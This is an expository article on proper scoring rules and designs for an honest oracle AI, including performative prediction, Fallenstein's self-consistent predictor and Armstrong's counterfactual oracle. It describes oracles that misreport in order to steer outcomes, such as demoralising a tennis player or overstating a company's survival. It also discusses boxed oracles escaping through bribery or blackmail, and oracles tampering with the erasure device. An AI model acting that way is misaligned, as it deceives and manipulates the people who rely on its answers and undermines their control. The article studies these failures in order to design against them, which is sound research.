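# Proper scoring rules and myopia in designs for an honest oracle AI

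## Oracle AI and the scoring rules meant to keep it honest

An oracle AI is a system whose only job is to answer questions or make predictions. A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against what later happens, designed so that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. AI safety researchers have proposed rewarding an oracle with a proper scoring rule, which should leave it no reason to distort its answers. The mathematical argument is short and sound, but it depends on conditions that an oracle can easily break. The oracle's answer may change the event it is about. An oracle that cares about later scores may also accept a lower score now to improve them, which is why much of the discussion is about "myopia", a loose name for several ways in which a predictor might not look beyond the current question.

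### A machine that only answers

An oracle is attractive because it lets people use a very capable system without letting it act. It answers with a number or a sentence, and people decide what to do next, whereas an AI agent might place trades, run programs or send messages to reach a goal. For this idea, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and the tenth chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The 2023 paper argues that a system that makes forecasts and does not pursue goals on its own could be safer and would still be useful for many purposes.

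*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how operators physically "box" an oracle so that it can affect its surroundings only through a single output channel. But the oracle can still affect the world through that channel. If it knew enough, it might use bribery, blackmail or a show of goodwill to get its operators to give it more control, or it might give answers whose consequences lead indirectly to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player got out surprisingly often. Such games are weak evidence about real systems, and Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers alone. They therefore make the worst-case assumption that at least one available answer leads to escape, and that escape brings the oracle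 the highest possible reward. Under that assumption, the oracle picks an answer that lets it escape, however good the box is. A designer therefore has to consider what the oracle gains by choosing one answer over another, which is what the theory of scoring rules addresses.

In this theory, a report is honest when it equals the predictor's belief. An oracle that believes there is a 0.7 chance of rain is honest if it reports 0.7, even if its weather model is poor, and dishonest if it reports 0.9, even if it rains. A scoring rule can at best secure honesty. How good an honest report is depends on what the oracle knows, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues value honest predictions on the condition that the predictor is capable enough. In a footnote, they also flag the assumption that the machine has beliefs definite enough to compare with its reports.

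### Two rules that work and one that does not

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The predictor believes that it will happen with probability q and reports p. A scoring rule S gives the predictor S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it does not, so by the predictor's own lights the report p has an expected score of

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever q is, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A rule that pays everyone the same amount whatever they report is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, but it is useless. The zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) list among their examples in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, is also proper but not strictly proper. It pays 1 if the outcome that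 the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 has the same expected score of 0.7 for every report above 0.5, and so has no incentive to report 0.7 rather than, say, 0.99.

The Brier score is minus the squared error, S(p, y) = −(p − y)². (Many authors leave out the minus sign and treat low scores as good.) Its propriety takes two lines of algebra. The expected score of report p under belief q is

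−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −p² + 2pq − q = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. So honesty is the unique best choice, and a misreport lowers the expected score by the square of the distance between report and belief.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who reports p scores ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below p = q and negative above it, so the honest report again maximises the expected score. With the sign reversed, this score is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

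A tempting third rule simply pays the forecaster the probability given to the outcome: p if the event happens, 1 − p if it does not. It looks fair, since a higher probability on the truth earns more. But the expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a straight line in p, and a straight line has its highest point at one end. A predictor that believes 0.7 does best by claiming certainty. Here are the expected scores for that belief:

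| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Bare probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery call this third rule the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". They find a close relative of it in a 1999 proposal for grading weather forecasts. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus still warns users against a naive score with the same kind of fault, before introducing the logarithmic score, which is the basis of all the site's own scores.

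The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when probabilities are near zero or one. If a predictor believes that a disaster has a 0.01 chance but reports 0.001, the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.000081, about a five-hundredth of the penalty for reporting 0.9 when one believes 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is about 0.014, roughly a tenth of the penalty for the same exaggeration. Both rules make honesty optimal, but the Brier score gives only a faint incentive to report small risks accurately. A person who consults an oracle about rare catastrophes would therefore have reason to prefer the logarithmic score, although it can fall without limit.

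### The curve behind every proper rule

These two rules belong to an infinite family, and a single theorem describes all of it. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery give for yes-or-no events, a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G, with slope G′, such that

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The theorem excludes rules with badly behaved infinite scores. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

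If the predictor believes the event has probability q but reports p, weighting the two possible scores by q and 1 − q gives an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). This is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve G at p, so choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent line. Because G is convex, its tangents never rise above it. The predictor therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting q, since the tangent at q meets the curve there, giving an expected score of G(q).

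For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. (Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles everything.) The slope is 2p − 1, and putting it into the formulas gives the Brier scores, −(1 − p)² for "yes" and −p² for "no". The table's entry for a report of 0.9 can also be found from the curve. At 0.9 the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so the tangent there has height −0.09 − 0.16 = −0.25 at 0.7. The tangent for an honest report of 0.7 touches the curve at −0.21.

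*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the same picture in terms of outcomes. The gap between the curve and the tangent at the forecast is the forecaster's loss, measured at 0 if the event doesn't happen and at 1 if it does. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.49 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does.

The converse of the theorem is also true. Every proper rule has a convex curve, even if its inventor didn't start from one. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the belief q is a straight line. If the rule is proper, the honest score at each belief is the highest of these lines at that point, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. The curve of the logarithmic score is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is minus the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

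### Why predictable events score better

G(q) is the highest expected score available to a predictor with belief q. For the Brier score it is −0.25 at a belief of 0.5, −0.21 at 0.7, −0.09 at 0.9 and about −0.01 at 0.99. An honest forecaster of coin tosses will therefore score worse than an honest forecaster of sunrises, because coin tosses are harder to predict. This difference can be larger than the penalty for dishonesty. A predictor that believes 0.95 but reports 0.8 has an expected score of −0.07, far better than the −0.21 of one that believes 0.7 and reports it honestly.

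Meteorologists ran into this long ago. Border illustrates it with the television weatherman of the film *L.A. Story*, who gets the forecast right days in advance because the weather in Los Angeles hardly varies. The usual remedy is a skill score, which takes the forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date, and divides it by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the score inside them is proper. The divisor depends on how the events turned out, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others, and a forecaster can gain by hedging. (For the Brier version the gain fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.)

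No scoring rule seems able to reward honesty without also rewarding predictability. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference forecast keeps the rule proper, but it only adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without flattening it. With enough tilt, one of the two certainties may score lower than an even chance, but never both. If G were flattened completely into a straight line, every tangent would coincide with it and all reports would score the same. The curvature that makes an honest report score better than a dishonest one also makes certainty, on average, score better than doubt.

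In the ordinary setting this is welcome, because the rule rewards gathering information. Suppose an oracle believes 0.7 and could run a further analysis that would move its belief to 0.9 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4. Its expected score is −0.21 without the analysis and 0.6 × (−0.09) + 0.4 × (−0.24) = −0.15 with it. The oracle will run the analysis if this gain of 0.06 outweighs the effort, and otherwise will skip it and honestly report 0.7. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) makes the general point that a rule that makes truthful reporting optimal for a paid analyst may still pay too little for costly research, and that proper rules can differ greatly in how much they pay for it.

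All this assumes that the predictor can only learn about the event. If it can also alter the event, it gets the same reward for making the event easier to predict.

### From the Weather Bureau to probability theory

Weather forecasters were the first to face this problem. According to Border, the practice of attaching rough probabilities to forecasts began in Western Australia in 1905 with W. E. Cooke, and an American critic promptly complained of the "bewildering complication of uncertainties". Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), written at the United States Weather Bureau, opens with the observation that people had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The quadratic score has since been called the Brier score. It is less clear whether Brier showed that it rewards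 honesty. Border finds his argument hard to follow, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving, in a paper published in 1952, that the logarithmic score rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery also trace the general idea back at least to Good. The word "proper" apparently came from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, introduced the convex curve to the subject in 1956 in a two-page note called "Measures of the Value of Information". McCarthy (1981) described the note in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. He had wanted to know how to pay a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, so that he would reveal his actual beliefs. He also wanted the weatherman to carry out whatever costly experiments his employer would have carried out in his place. His solution was to sell the weatherman the business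 and make a fair side bet with him about the weather. McCarthy added that Andrew Gleason had found an error in the case of just two possible weathers, and that he himself had lost interest and "never understood exactly what was at issue".

McCarthy did not prove the characterisation, but A. D. Hendrickson and R. J. Buehler supplied a full proof in 1971. In the same year, L. J. Savage worked out the correspondence between proper rules and convex functions for finite sets of outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), his paper used the rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. This use goes beyond grading forecasts, because if people's bets and reports under such a rule reveal a definite number, that number can arguably be called their probability. Savage described one version of his representation as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery, whose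 report appeared as a journal article in 2007, made it rigorous and extended it to outcomes of any kind, including continuous quantities such as temperature. Oesterheld and colleagues build their analysis of oracles on this form of the theorem.

The two classic rules also differ when there are more than two outcomes. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the rest among the other outcomes. Up to a change of scale, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule in this setting that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

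### What the guarantee takes for granted

The algebra shows which report has the highest expected score, so it guarantees honest reports only if the predictor maximises expected score. This assumption simplifies how human forecasters behave. Whether it holds for an AI system depends on what training produced, which can't be determined from the scoring rule alone.

The predictor must also be risk-neutral, meaning it cares about the average score and not the spread. In an example from Liu and Saona, an investor pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (r − x)²] for a report r, where x is 1 if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75. Honestly reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will therefore report 0.5 instead of 0.75.

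If the investor knows how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments to cancel the distortion. For example, if the analyst values a payment at its square root, she can pay the square of the score. If she doesn't know, she can let the score set the analyst's chance of winning a fixed prize, since anyone who wants the prize wants the best chance of getting it. Without a lottery of this kind, she generally cannot learn exact probabilities from an analyst whose attitude to risk is unknown. Payments that depend only on the report and the outcome can then reveal little more than which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely. The problem may be milder for an oracle, because the designer can set the score itself as the objective instead of using money, which adds less value as the amount grows. This again depends on what the system ends up optimising for.

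The predictor must also have no other stake in what it reports. Suppose that an oracle scored by the Brier rule also gains 0.2 times whatever probability it states, perhaps because its users reward it for sounding confident. If it believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected payoff is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + 0.2p, which peaks at p = q + 0.1, so an oracle that believes 0.7 reports 0.8. Multiplying the score by ten shrinks the exaggeration to 0.01, so a designer can outweigh a small outside stake by scaling up the score. This fails when the outside stake is large, and the extreme case is the oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine, which values escape more than any score. Contests that give a single prize to the best forecaster also create an outside stake, because a bold forecast can have a better chance of finishing first than an honest one.

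The last assumption is that the forecast does not affect the event. In the proof for the Brier score, the term −q(1 − q) could be ignored when choosing p only because q stayed fixed as p varied. McCarthy made the condition explicit in 1956, assuming that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*; the bracketed word is theirs). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. The condition holds for a weatherman and his employer, since forecasting rain does not cause it. But people consult an oracle so that they can act on its answers. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts stock prices. Traders who read the prediction buy or sell because of it, which affects whether it comes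 true.

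## Two ways a report can earn a better score

Once people act on a forecast, the forecaster no longer has a single belief to report. An oracle might believe that a struggling company has a 0.6 chance of surviving the year if it publishes one forecast, and a 0.7 chance if it publishes a higher one that reassures the company's lenders. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts.

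Oesterheld and colleagues describe this influence with a response function f. If the oracle reports p, the event has probability q = f(p). The function is constant for the weatherman and increasing for the company. The oracle doesn't need to know exactly how the lenders will react, because f(p) averages over their possible reactions.

In this setting, a report p is honest if it equals the belief that the oracle holds after making it. This requires f(p) = p, so an honest report is a fixed point of the response function f.

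### Accuracy and predictability

The expected Brier score keeps the form it had before, except that q now depends on p:

expected score = −[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)], with q = f(p).

The report affects this formula in two ways. The first term penalizes the oracle for any gap between its report and q, the probability of the event. The report also influences the outcome, so q itself depends on it. The second term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is, so it varies with the report too. An oracle can therefore raise its score by reporting more accurately or by choosing a report that makes the event more predictable.

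Suppose the company's chance of survival is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when the oracle reports p. That chance is 0.3 if the oracle calls survival impossible and 0.8 if it calls survival certain. The only honest report is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

| Report p | Chance of survival q | Inaccuracy (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
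| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

The oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting that the company is certain to survive, although it believes the company would still have a 0.2 chance of failing after that report. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when its influence on the outcome is included. A small overstatement reduces accuracy only slightly because the error is squared. Raising the report from 0.6 to 0.8 loses 0.01 in accuracy and gains 0.03 in predictability.

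The same is true of every proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. Each has a convex curve G, and a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome can only choose a tangent to it. A forecaster that can influence the outcome also moves q, the point at which the tangent's height gives the expected score, and may be able to move it to where the curve is higher.

In ordinary forecasting contests, the predictability term does not affect comparisons between contestants. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, splits a contestant's expected squared error in a prediction tournament into the same two parts. All contestants forecast the same events with the same chances, so the unpredictability of the questions cancels when one contestant's score is subtracted from another's. The difference depends only on how well each of them estimates probabilities. The term need not cancel when an oracle chooses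 between two reports, because each report comes with its own chance of survival.

The person who asks the question can't repair the score by removing the second term, because she sees only whether the company survived and doesn't know q. (Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows f and the principal does not.) She could estimate the term from the report and add p(1 − p) to the Brier score to compensate, but the rule would then no longer be proper, even for events that the oracle can't affect. The added term rewards the oracle for reporting uncertainty, so it would report more than it has. With a fixed belief q, the expected score would become −2p² + (2q + 1)p − q, which peaks at p = (2q + 1)/4, so an oracle that believes 0.7 would report 0.6.

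Chan (2022) reaches the same conclusion in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* by modelling an expert whose prediction changes the true probability of a yes-or-no event. Strictly proper rules don't deter the expert from manipulating the event, so Chan adds audits to the model as a fix. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* finds that the incentive also arises in advice, where an agent scored on accuracy gets a better score by steering the person it advises towards actions with more predictable results.

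### Ten tennis matches

AI safety researchers had described the problem some years earlier. Benja Fallenstein's post *Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)* appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) site for technical work on AI alignment. LessWrong (2014) dates the post to 15 November 2014. The forum opened to the public in March 2015 but had been active in private for several months, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), which fits that date. Fallenstein began with the general worry that an oracle trying to answer as many questions truthfully as it can might have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones.

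The post illustrates this worry with a toy problem. A tennis player will play ten matches, normally with a 0.75 chance of winning each. Before the first match, a predictor must predict whether the player will win or lose each one, and its goal is to get as many right as possible. The player sees the predictions after two matches. If all ten predictions are losses, the player becomes demoralized and is certain to lose the remaining eight matches. Any other set of predictions doesn't change the player's chances.

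If the predictor calls ten wins, it expects 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 correct calls. If it calls ten losses, it expects only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 correct calls from the first two matches, but it gets all of the last eight right, for a total of 8.5. So it calls ten losses, even though it believes the first two calls are probably wrong, because they help break the player's spirit.

Fallenstein's predictor guesses the outcome of each match and gets a point for each correct guess. It can't report a probability such as 0.75, and its scoring isn't strictly proper, but false reports can also earn a better score under a strictly proper rule. Suppose the predictor reports a probability of winning for each of the ten matches and is scored by the Brier rule. Suppose also that the player loses heart and is certain to lose the last eight matches if all ten reports are 0. Honest reports of 0.75 then have an expected total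 of 10 × (−0.1875) = −1.875. Reports of 0 throughout have an expected score of −0.75 on each of the first two matches and 0 on the other eight, for a better total of −1.5. The false reports on the first two matches lower the expected score by 1.125 through inaccuracy, but the certain defeats in the last eight raise it by 1.5 by removing unpredictability.

The logarithmic score seems to avoid this problem only because, in the example, the player is discouraged only by reports of exactly 0, and a report of 0 on a match that the player goes on to win scores negative infinity. Suppose instead that the player gives up whenever all ten reports are below 0.5. The predictor can then report 0.49 for the first two matches and 0 for the rest, with an expected logarithmic score of about −1.41. Honest reports of 0.75 score about −5.62. The logarithmic rule limits which false reports can raise the predictor's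 expected score, but it leaves a larger reward for misreporting.

### A report that is best with its influence held fixed

Fallenstein's remedy starts from the fact that the prediction appears twice in the formula for the expected score, once where the formula compares it with the outcomes and once where it determines how likely those outcomes are. Ideally the predictor would optimise only the first appearance.

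One way to do this would be to give the predictor a prior opinion about which prediction it will make. It could then use that opinion to estimate how the matches are likely to go, and choose the predictions that fit best. Fallenstein remarked that this is not well specified, because nothing determines what the prior opinion should be. The actual proposal removes the arbitrariness by requiring the opinion to be certain and correct. The predictor looks for a prediction p* such that no other prediction has a higher expected score under the outcome probabilities that p* produces. When it compares p* with an alternative, it ignores any effect the alternative would itself have on the outcomes.

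Predicting ten losses fails this test. That prediction leaves the player with a 0.75 chance of winning each of the first two matches and no chance in the last eight, so it would average 8.5 correct calls. In the same world, a prediction of two wins followed by eight losses would average 1.5 + 8 = 9.5. The predictor couldn't get this 9.5 by announcing the second prediction, because that would keep the player's spirits up and only 3.5 calls would be correct on average. The comparison shows only that the all-losses prediction doesn't fit the world it creates.

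Predicting ten wins passes the test. The player's chance of winning stays at 0.75, so the expected number of correct predictions is 7.5, and a rival report's expected score falls by half a point for each win it changes to a loss. The all-losses rival now scores only 2.5, because the test holds the player's morale where the prediction of ten wins left it. Predicting any mixture of wins and losses would also leave the chance at 0.75 and would therefore score lower than predicting ten wins, so ten wins is the only solution.

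Under a strictly proper rule, if the probability of the event is held at f(p*), the best report is f(p*), so p* passes the test exactly when p* = f(p*). The reports that meet Fallenstein's condition are therefore exactly the honest ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same of what they call performatively stable reports, which are best for the distribution they themselves bring about. In the company example, a report of 1 fails because it makes the chance of survival 0.8, and with the chance held there, a report of 0.8 would score −0.16 instead of −0.20. A report of 0.6 passes because it makes the chance of survival 0.6.

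Fallenstein used a thought experiment to explain why such a predictor should have no motive to manipulate. One machine is on Earth and talks to the tennis player. Another is on the Moon, where it tries to predict the matches and can only watch. The machine on Earth has the source code of the one on the Moon, uses it to work out what that machine will predict, and announces the same prediction. The machine on the Moon follows causal decision theory, meaning that it judges each option only by what choosing it would cause. Because nothing it does causes anything on Earth, it treats the announcement and the player's mood as fixed when it compares predictions, and picks the one that best fits the matches.

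The image works only with that decision theory. A machine that followed updateless decision theory would choose as if it were setting a policy for everything that reproduces its reasoning, including the machine on Earth. It would see that if it predicts ten losses, ten losses will be announced, and it would manipulate the player from the Moon as readily as from Earth. The distance prevents manipulation only if the predictor ignores the link between its choice and the announcement.

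Fallenstein's proposal is therefore a way of choosing a prediction and leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Predicting ten wins still scores a point less on average than predicting ten losses, so a predictor that maximises its score will still predict ten losses. A designer would have to build a system that searches for self-consistent predictions even when they score lower.

### Why a solution exists once reports are random

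Some situations have no self-consistent prediction. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example in which policy makers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half. Cases stay low with distancing and become numerous without it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is correct. Predicting simply "many" or "few" cases also fails, because each prediction brings about the opposite outcome.

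Fallenstein's solution was to let the predictor randomise. The machine on the Moon chooses a probability for each possible prediction and draws a prediction accordingly. The machine on Earth independently draws its announcement from the same distribution. A distribution passes the test if the machine on the Moon can't raise its expected score by switching to another while the machine on Earth keeps using the original. In the Covid-19 example, tossing a fair coin between "many" and "few" passes. The machine on Earth then causes many cases half the time, so the machine on the Moon is right half the time whatever it predicts and can't gain by switching.

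A solution of this kind always exists when the number of possible predictions is finite, for the same reason that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. With a single fixed prediction, switching from "few" to "many" can move the outcome from one extreme to the other without reaching a point where the two agree. If predictions are instead chosen at random, a small change in their probabilities on Earth only slightly changes the expected score of each prediction on the Moon. Standard fixed-point theorems then guarantee a distribution that is a best response to itself.

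The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an oracle can meet the condition and still give a useless answer. In the Covid-19 example, there are few cases whenever the machine on Earth announces "many" and many cases whenever it announces "few", so the announcement people hear is always wrong. Only the machine on the Moon is ever right, and nobody reads its separately drawn guess. This failure is serious for an oracle that people consult to learn what will happen. Fallenstein admitted that parts of the randomised version were uncomfortable and put off discussing them.

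### When the answer settles the outcome

A commenter on the post questioned whether "non-manipulative" has a clear meaning once a prediction affects its outcome. Suppose you ask someone to predict whether you will take box A or box B, and you will take whichever box they name. They can't avoid deciding for you, so neither answer is neutral. The commenter thought the tennis example was a less blatant case of the same thing, and so did not find it obvious that predicting ten losses is wrong.

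This objection is right about the boxes, and Fallenstein's condition doesn't help there. Both "box A" and "box B" pass the test, since each is perfectly accurate once spoken. Fallenstein proposed breaking such ties by an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order, but the chosen answer is still just as much an intervention. The objection is less convincing for the tennis player. The predictor says the player will lose the first two matches while believing that the player will probably win them, and we can fault that without deciding what an uninfluenced match would look like. The condition detects influence only when it comes with a misreport of this kind.

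The tennis example happens to supply one because two matches take place before the player sees the predictions. If the player saw them before the first match and then lost all ten, predicting ten losses would score a perfect 10. It would also pass the test, since no rival prediction could score higher. Predicting ten wins would pass too, and the test alone would not favour the prediction that leaves the player's morale intact. Choosing among several self-consistent predictions is a separate problem.

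Fallenstein had such doubts from the beginning and presented the condition as an idea worth exploring, without claiming that it was known to be safe. It worked in the toy problem, and the Moon gave some intuition for why, but there might be a large class of realistic cases in which the only solutions involve the predictor plainly manipulating people. The *Forum Digest* (2015), a survey of the forum's early posts, lists the proposal next to an alternative by Stuart Armstrong, who suggested asking the oracle what would happen if it gave no answer.

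## The counterfactual oracle, scored only when nobody reads its answer

In a short reply to Fallenstein, Armstrong argued that the tennis problem had a much simpler solution. The predictor's message first passes through a randomised "scrubber" that has a tiny chance of erasing it. The predictor optimises its accuracy on the assumption that the scrubber has erased the message. A tennis player who never sees the predictions can't be discouraged by them, so the predictor forecasts ten wins. The scrubber hardly ever erases the message, so people nearly always get to read the prediction.

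The scrubber also settles the case that Fallenstein's condition leaves open, in which the player sees the predictions before the first match. When nobody sees a prediction, the player's chance of winning must be the usual 0.75, so the predictor again forecasts ten wins.

Armstrong and O'Rorke turned this into a full design in their 2017 paper, which they revised in 2018, and called it the counterfactual oracle.

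### A reward that depends on erasure

Suppose a user, whom Armstrong and O'Rorke call Alice, wants to know a quantity F that will become public later, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle gives an answer o, and a random device then decides whether to erase it. Call the erasure event E. If E occurs, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic checker compares it with F once F is known. If E does not occur, Alice reads the answer and the oracle gets zero, however accurate it was. The reward is therefore

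I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, presents the design as a coin flip between two modes. In "read mode" people see the answer, but the reward is always 0. In "reward mode" the outcome determines the reward, but nobody sees the answer, so it can't affect the outcome. Neither mode therefore has a causal path from the answer, through the world, to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same conclusion from a diagram with two copies of the world, one actual and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

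The scoring rule can be any rule of the form

S(F, o) = g(o) + g′(o)(F − o),

where g is a convex function with slope g′. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the quadratic rule as their example. Taking g(x) = x² gives F² − (F − o)², which is minus the squared error plus a term that the oracle can't affect while its answer stays hidden.

This rule elicits an expected value, not a whole distribution. If the company is equally likely to make 2 or 10, the best answer is 6, although the company will certainly not make 6. Alice can still get a probability by letting F be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, which turns the formula into the one for yes-or-no events. To learn the whole distribution of profits with this rule, she would have to ask a series of such questions, such as whether the profit will exceed 3, then 4, and so on.

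The proof that honesty pays is the tangent argument again. Write 𝔼 for expected value, and let m = 𝔼(F | E) be the value of F that the oracle expects if the device erases its answer. The expected reward for answering o is

P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E) = P(E) · [g(o) + g′(o)(m − o)].

The expression in square brackets is the value at m of the line tangent to g at o, so the oracle does best by answering o = m.

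The argument requires that the oracle's answer not change P(E) or m. P(E) stays fixed only if the oracle can't influence the random device, which it would have an incentive to do. If the score is minus the squared error, it is never above zero, while an answer that people read scores exactly zero, so the oracle would prefer to have its answers read. If the score is always positive, it would prefer to have them erased. The value of m stays fixed only if a hidden answer has no effect on anything that bears on F.

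Because P(E) only multiplies the expected score, the best answer is the same whether the device erases one answer in ten or one in a million. But when erasures are rare, the oracle loses less by answering badly, which makes outside stakes more dangerous. If only one answer in a hundred counts, an outside gain of 0.002 times the stated probability distorts the report as much as a gain of 0.2 times that probability would under the ordinary Brier score. Alice can offset this by multiplying the score by a hundred.

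### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design in a simulation. A small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies and learned only from the episodes in which the device erased its prediction. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. During training, the network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes, but not in those where people read the prediction.

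The remaining error comes from the design and not from poor learning. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. The network learns to answer 6, which is exactly right when the device erases it. When people read the 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only answer that would come true once people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. (Armstrong and O'Rorke don't give this last figure, but it follows from their formula.)

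An oracle that learned from the episodes people read could drift towards 10.5. Having seen that an answer of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, it might answer 7.8 next time, and so on:

| Answer | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (counterfactual oracle) | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 6 | 9.53 |
| 10.5 (self-consistent) | 6 | 10.5 |

A commenter on Armstrong's original reply had proposed deliberately taking a few of these steps, in case people don't behave sensibly when a prediction is missing. Oracle 0 outputs nothing, and each later oracle predicts what would happen if people read the previous oracle's output. For this company, oracles 1, 2 and 3 would answer 6, 7.8 and 8.88. The commenter was wary of taking the sequence to its limit, because subtle feedback loops would determine which self-consistent answer it reached. They suggested choosing the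 number of steps at random, with three the most likely.

The simulation confirms the algebra in a setting where erasure works perfectly and the network can only output numbers. It can't show whether a much more capable system would look for ways around the erasure.

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function at all. Armstrong (2019) argued in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it doesn't. Armstrong describes a system that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the device erases a prediction, a special symbol e enters the system's record. The system always predicts what it would expect to observe if e had just appeared, whether or not it has. As long as no information leaks out, the next observation after an e has the same probabilities whatever the system predicted, so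 the prediction doesn't depend on itself.

Armstrong argues that such a prediction is easier to interpret than a self-confirming one. It describes what we would have observed had we not seen the prediction, whereas we can't tell what value a self-confirming prediction will take unless we understand the world very well. He also suggests running the system with and without the assumption of erasure and comparing the results to see how manipulative a prediction could be. For the company above, the two answers would be 6 and 10.5.

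### Learning from episodes chosen at random

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. Erasing an answer means choosing the current episode for training. The correct label comes from the world without any influence from the oracle, a simple program measures the distance between the label and the answer, and the oracle adjusts. The oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it, so it can eventually adapt when the world changes.

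Random selection separates this design from training a system once and then releasing it. Dai takes the point from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which proposes labelling a random subset of the cases a system handles in use, chosen only after the system has responded. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well on the other cases.

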